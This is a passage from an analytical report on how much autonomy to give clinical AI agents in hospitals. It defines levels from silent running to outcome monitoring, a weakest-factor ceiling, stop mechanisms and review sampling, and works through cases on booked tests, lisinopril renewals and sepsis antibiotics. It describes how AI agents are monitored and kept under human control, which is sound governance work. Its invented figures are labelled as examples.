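Level 3 looks better with the vendor's figure and Level 2 with the cautious one, so the choice of level for an untested agent depends almost entirely on whose guess the hospital uses.

The best approach is to use the weakest-factor rule to set the highest permitted level, then use the calculation to choose a level at or below it. For example, a hospital might find that all three factors support Level 3 but still choose Level 2 because its patients lose nothing by waiting.

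### When the weakest factor blocks useful care

Under this rule, one poor rating limits the agent's level even if the other two are good. A remote practice might have a well-tested agent and suitable patients but nobody who can stop the agent at night. The agent would then stay at Level 2, which requires a clinician's approval, even though the practice may have wanted the agent because it is short of clinicians.

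Participants in PHTI's workshop wanted regulators and buyers to compare AI with the care patients receive now, and noted that only about half of patients receive care that follows guidelines. They also thought that poorer health systems might accept less evidence where the alternatives are demonstrably worse. One participant warned that "setting unrealistic evidence bars risks denying care to the people who need it most".

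The rule is also sensitive to rating errors. Suppose all three factors really support Level 3, and each assessment has a one in five chance of coming out too low. At least one will be too low 49% of the time, so the agent will get a stricter level than the factors support.

But the ceiling only limits what the agent may do without approval, so patients can still benefit from its work. A doctor elsewhere can approve the remote practice's renewals on the same day. The rule also shows what needs fixing, which a total score would hide. The practice could join a shared monitoring service and train a local nurse to stop the agent. If maturity were the weak factor, a busy clinic could run the agent silently and have useful evidence within weeks.

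The comparison with current care can't justify authorising an untested agent, because nobody can know that the agent is better than no treatment without an estimate of how often it is wrong. PHTI's report says that confidence is hard to build without agreed minimum standards. A second assessor can correct a rating that is too low. It is rarer for all three ratings to be too high. If each also had a one in five chance of being too high, and the errors were independent, this would happen less than 1% of the time.

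This reply does not cover patients who need a decision sooner than any clinician, on site or remote, can give one. For them, an organisation could reasonably allow one level above the ceiling for a fixed period, perhaps three months. It should first measure how many patients go untreated and how often the agent makes errors on local cases. Someone whose budget does not benefit from the exception should make the decision. The exception should not apply when the weak factor is maturity, because the case for the exception depends on knowing the error rate.

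### Criteria for Levels 0 to 5

To hold a level, an agent must meet every condition in that level's row. A dagger (†) marks a criterion based on a published proposal, and the unmarked criteria are inferences from the evidence on approval, settings, governance and testing.

| Level | Permitted actions | Setting | Governance | Evidence | Lower or stop if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, silent running | Any, provided the output influences no decision† | Someone can respond if a patient mentions an emergency | A named owner; access only to the data needed | Good results on benchmarks and past records | An output reaches staff or patients |
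| 1, advice or draft | Advice and drafts, including on high-risk treatment† | The clinician has the time and information to judge | Drafts kept apart from approved records, with edits logged† | Review of past cases finds the output clinically appropriate† | Clinicians often miss planted errors |
| 2, approval before action | Tests, referrals and drug adjustments that a clinician confirms† | A clinician can answer before waiting does serious harm | Narrow access and automatic rule checks† | Local testing meets thresholds set in advance† | Results breach a threshold, or the model changes without a retest† |
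| 3, review after action | Reversible actions within fixed limits | Later review can still prevent most of the harm | An immediate stop mechanism†, with someone able to use it at any hour | Live local cases confirm the thresholds†; no serious error in 300 cases | A serious incident occurs, or reviews run late |
| 4, sampled review | Frequent actions with moderate impact† | Staff can reach patients and correct errors | Full review of flagged and disputed cases†; staff able to resume reviewing every case | No serious error in 3,000 cases | Errors in the sample reach the alarm set in advance |
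| 5, outcome monitoring only | Monitoring, reminders and bookings that leave treatment unchanged† | A wrong action does little harm | Audit logs and clinician override†; overall results tracked | A good record at Level 4; results compared with the care patients get now† | Results worsen, or the task starts to affect treatment |

The permitted actions at Levels 1, 2 and 5 largely follow Thongprayoon and colleagues, and the logs and override at Level 5 come from the proposal for heart failure care. The separation of drafts, the access limits, the rule checks and the stop mechanism come from Xu and colleagues. Wójcik and colleagues proposed the ban on using silent output, the thresholds set before testing, the confirmation on live cases, the retest after a model change and the rules for sampling. PHTI proposed reviewing past cases for assistive tools and comparing results with current care.

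The figures of 300 and 3,000 cases are inferences and apply to drug orders. They correspond to upper bounds of 1% and 0.1% on the rate of serious error. The 3,000-case figure is stricter than the 1,250 cases after which some of Utah's pilots may move to sampling. An agent that only books appointments needs fewer cases because its mistakes matter less. Level 5 excludes drug orders because a hospital could hardly detect a rare fatal error from overall results. Narrow devices that regulators have tested for the purpose, such as automated insulin pumps, are an exception.

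Even the marked criteria are mostly expert judgement, since a criterion can be published without being tested. *Large language models in healthcare*, a scoping review, sets minimum standards for three risk tiers. It bases them on regulatory guidance and risk management principles, and they have yet to be validated in practice. Of the studies it reviewed, 89% relied on benchmarks or simulations. Xu and colleagues found only six pilot deployments and six prospective studies in their set of 223.

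### Booking missed tests after discharge

Suppose a hospital sends a patient home on a new diuretic and orders a kidney and potassium test for the following week. The patient doesn't attend. An agent detects the missed test, books another appointment and texts the patient.

This is an R0 task because a doctor has already decided that the patient needs the test. A mistaken booking wastes a journey and perhaps a blood sample. If the agent makes 1,000 bookings a month and 2% are wrong, a member of staff who approved every booking and caught 60% of the errors would prevent 12 wasted appointments a month. At two minutes per booking, this would take about 33 hours a month.

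The hospital's patients and governance could both support Level 5, but the agent has no track record yet, so it should start at Level 4. After a few months with few errors, it could move to Level 5.

The more dangerous error is overlooking a patient who missed the test, and staff can't find it by sampling bookings. Each month, they should therefore check some discharged patients for whom the agent did nothing. If 5% of patients with a missed test never get a message, the hospital needs to know, even if every booking the agent makes is correct.

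Under this authorisation, the agent should alert a clinician the same day if the patient has recently fainted or has worsening kidney results, not just offer the next free appointment. It also may not order a test that no doctor has requested. *Designing and evaluating large language model-enabled clinical decision support for heart failure* allows software to flag a missing appointment automatically, but calls for a clinician to confirm any suggestion that kidney monitoring is overdue after a drug change. Ordering a new test would therefore start at Level 2.

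### Renewing blood pressure drugs in two practices

A large health system and a two-doctor rural practice want to use the same version of the lisinopril renewal agent. The agent continues the existing dose for stable adults and escalates everyone else. In both places, it should also require a recent blood pressure reading within the patient's target range. According to PHTI's report, only about one in four American adults with high blood pressure has it under control, so even a correctly processed renewal can prolong inadequate treatment.

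| | Large health system | Two-doctor rural practice |
|---|---|---|
| Renewals (invented) | 200 a day | 15 a day |
| Setting supports | Level 4: full records, and staff who telephone patients | Level 3: doctors know the patients, but hospital results arrive late |
| Governance supports | Level 4: tested alarms and a night supervisor who can stop the agent | Level 2: nobody watches the agent at night or at weekends |
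| Maturity supports | Level 3: 1,200 local cases with no serious error | Level 2: 100 local cases with no serious error |
| Ceiling | Level 3 | Level 2 |

The large system may use Level 3, but not for every request. Approval beforehand is still safer for patients who have weeks of tablets left and can easily wait. When a patient has one tablet left on a Friday evening and can't wait, the agent should renew the prescription at once and a doctor should check the case afterwards. The authorisation can state the dividing line, perhaps three days' supply.

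Level 3 saves the doctors no time, because 200 renewals at two minutes each take nearly seven hours a day at either level. Level 4 would save time, since a 10% sample would take 40 minutes, plus the time for escalated cases. The large system needs 1,800 more clean cases to qualify, which would take nine days at its current volume.

Approving 15 renewals takes the rural practice half an hour a day. That is a burden on two doctors, but a far smaller one than "no one available to approve" suggests. A remote doctor could cover when both are away. The agent can also collect the blood pressure reading and the latest potassium result beforehand, so that the doctors spend the half hour on judgement rather than searching.

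The practice would need about 200 working days to collect 3,000 cases of its own. Cases from the large system should count towards this total, because the software and the task are the same, but they cannot show how the agent handles late hospital results. Even at Level 4, a 10% sample of about 300 renewals a month would contain 30 cases, too few to detect a moderate rise in errors quickly.

Wójcik and colleagues would similarly restrict small trial sites to uses with low or moderate impact unless the company running the trial supplies documentation, training and monitoring. The rural practice could move to Level 3 for patients about to run out of tablets once it had 300 clean cases, provided the large system monitored the agent and a local nurse could stop it.

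### Starting antibiotics for suspected sepsis at night

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection, and patients in septic shock can deteriorate within hours. Suppose an agent in an emergency department concludes at 3 a.m. that a patient is likely to have sepsis, based on pulse, temperature and blood results. It could start intravenous antibiotics at once or ask the doctor on duty.

Every published scheme puts this near the top of its scale. Xu and colleagues rate it R3, the regulators' grid places it in category IV, and *Navigating Healthcare AI Governance* gives AI-driven sepsis intervention as an example of its highest tier. *A pragmatic risk-stratified framework for using large language models in intensive care* describes autonomous treatment recommendations and drug dosing by general-purpose language models as unsuitable for routine use, and would confine them to well-governed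 research and controlled pilots.

The setting supports no more than Level 2, even with strong governance. The department may not have the patient's history, including any record of a penicillin allergy, and nobody can take back a dose that has caused a severe allergic reaction. The symptoms also have other causes, such as heart failure, which need different treatment.

Waiting can do serious harm too, so the hospital has to know how long approval takes. In an invented example, 40 of every 100 patients the agent flags need antibiotics immediately and 60 do not. The doctor correctly refuses 36 of the 60 unnecessary orders. Most unnecessary doses do little harm and a few do a great deal, with an average of 2 units per dose. Each minute of waiting does 0.05 units of harm to a patient who needs antibiotics.

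| Time until the doctor answers | Harm prevented by refusals | Harm from waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 72 | 20 |
| 36 minutes | 72 | 72 |
| 90 minutes | 72 | 180 |

Requiring approval is worthwhile if the doctor answers within about half an hour. The example ignores the possibility that the doctor wrongly refuses treatment to some patients who need it, which would make the limit shorter. A 90-minute wait for a hospital's night doctor is dangerous, and the better remedy is to shorten the wait.

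The agent should therefore prepare the antibiotic order at Level 2, within a supervised pilot. It should show the allergy record and the results behind its conclusion. If the doctor does not answer within five minutes, it should call a second clinician, and the order should never go through without approval. Where law and hospital policy allow, a trained nurse at the bedside could approve the first dose under a written protocol.

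The blood tests can have a looser level. Doctors want to know which bacteria are present and how well the circulation is working whether or not they give antibiotics, and an unnecessary blood sample does little harm. Once the agent has met the criteria, it could order these tests at Level 3 while it waits for an answer about the antibiotics.

### Where reasonable people would choose differently

Better data would narrow some disagreements. For overdue tests that no doctor has ordered, a hospital could defend Level 3 instead of Level 2, because a blood test is low risk and waiting can leave a potassium problem undiscovered. Others would object that extra tests produce borderline results and more work for doctors. The hospital could check both claims by counting how many of the agent's proposed tests doctors reject, and how many of the rest change a patient's treatment.

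For renewals, someone who shares the American College of Physicians' view would keep Level 2 permanently, however rarely the agent makes a mistake, because a doctor reviewing a refill may discover that an illness is getting worse. Someone persuaded by the argument for comparing AI with current care would move to Level 4 sooner, since busy doctors may hardly look at refill requests. The choice should depend mainly on how often a doctor's review finds something important that the agent missed. If that happens once in 50 renewals, Level 4 is hard to defend. If it happens once in 5,000, the doctor could probably do more good by seeing patients whose blood pressure is too high.

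The sepsis case divides people over values as well as facts. A cautious hospital would stay at Level 1 and have the doctor write the order, accepting a few minutes' delay to make sure someone has thought about the patient. A small emergency department whose only doctor also covers the wards might want Level 3 for patients in shock with a documented absence of drug allergies. The department could have fewer deaths overall, but some patients might die from a drug that no clinician chose for them. People who regard such a death as worse than one caused by delay will demand a larger overall benefit before they accept Level 3, and they can't determine from error rates how much larger it should be.
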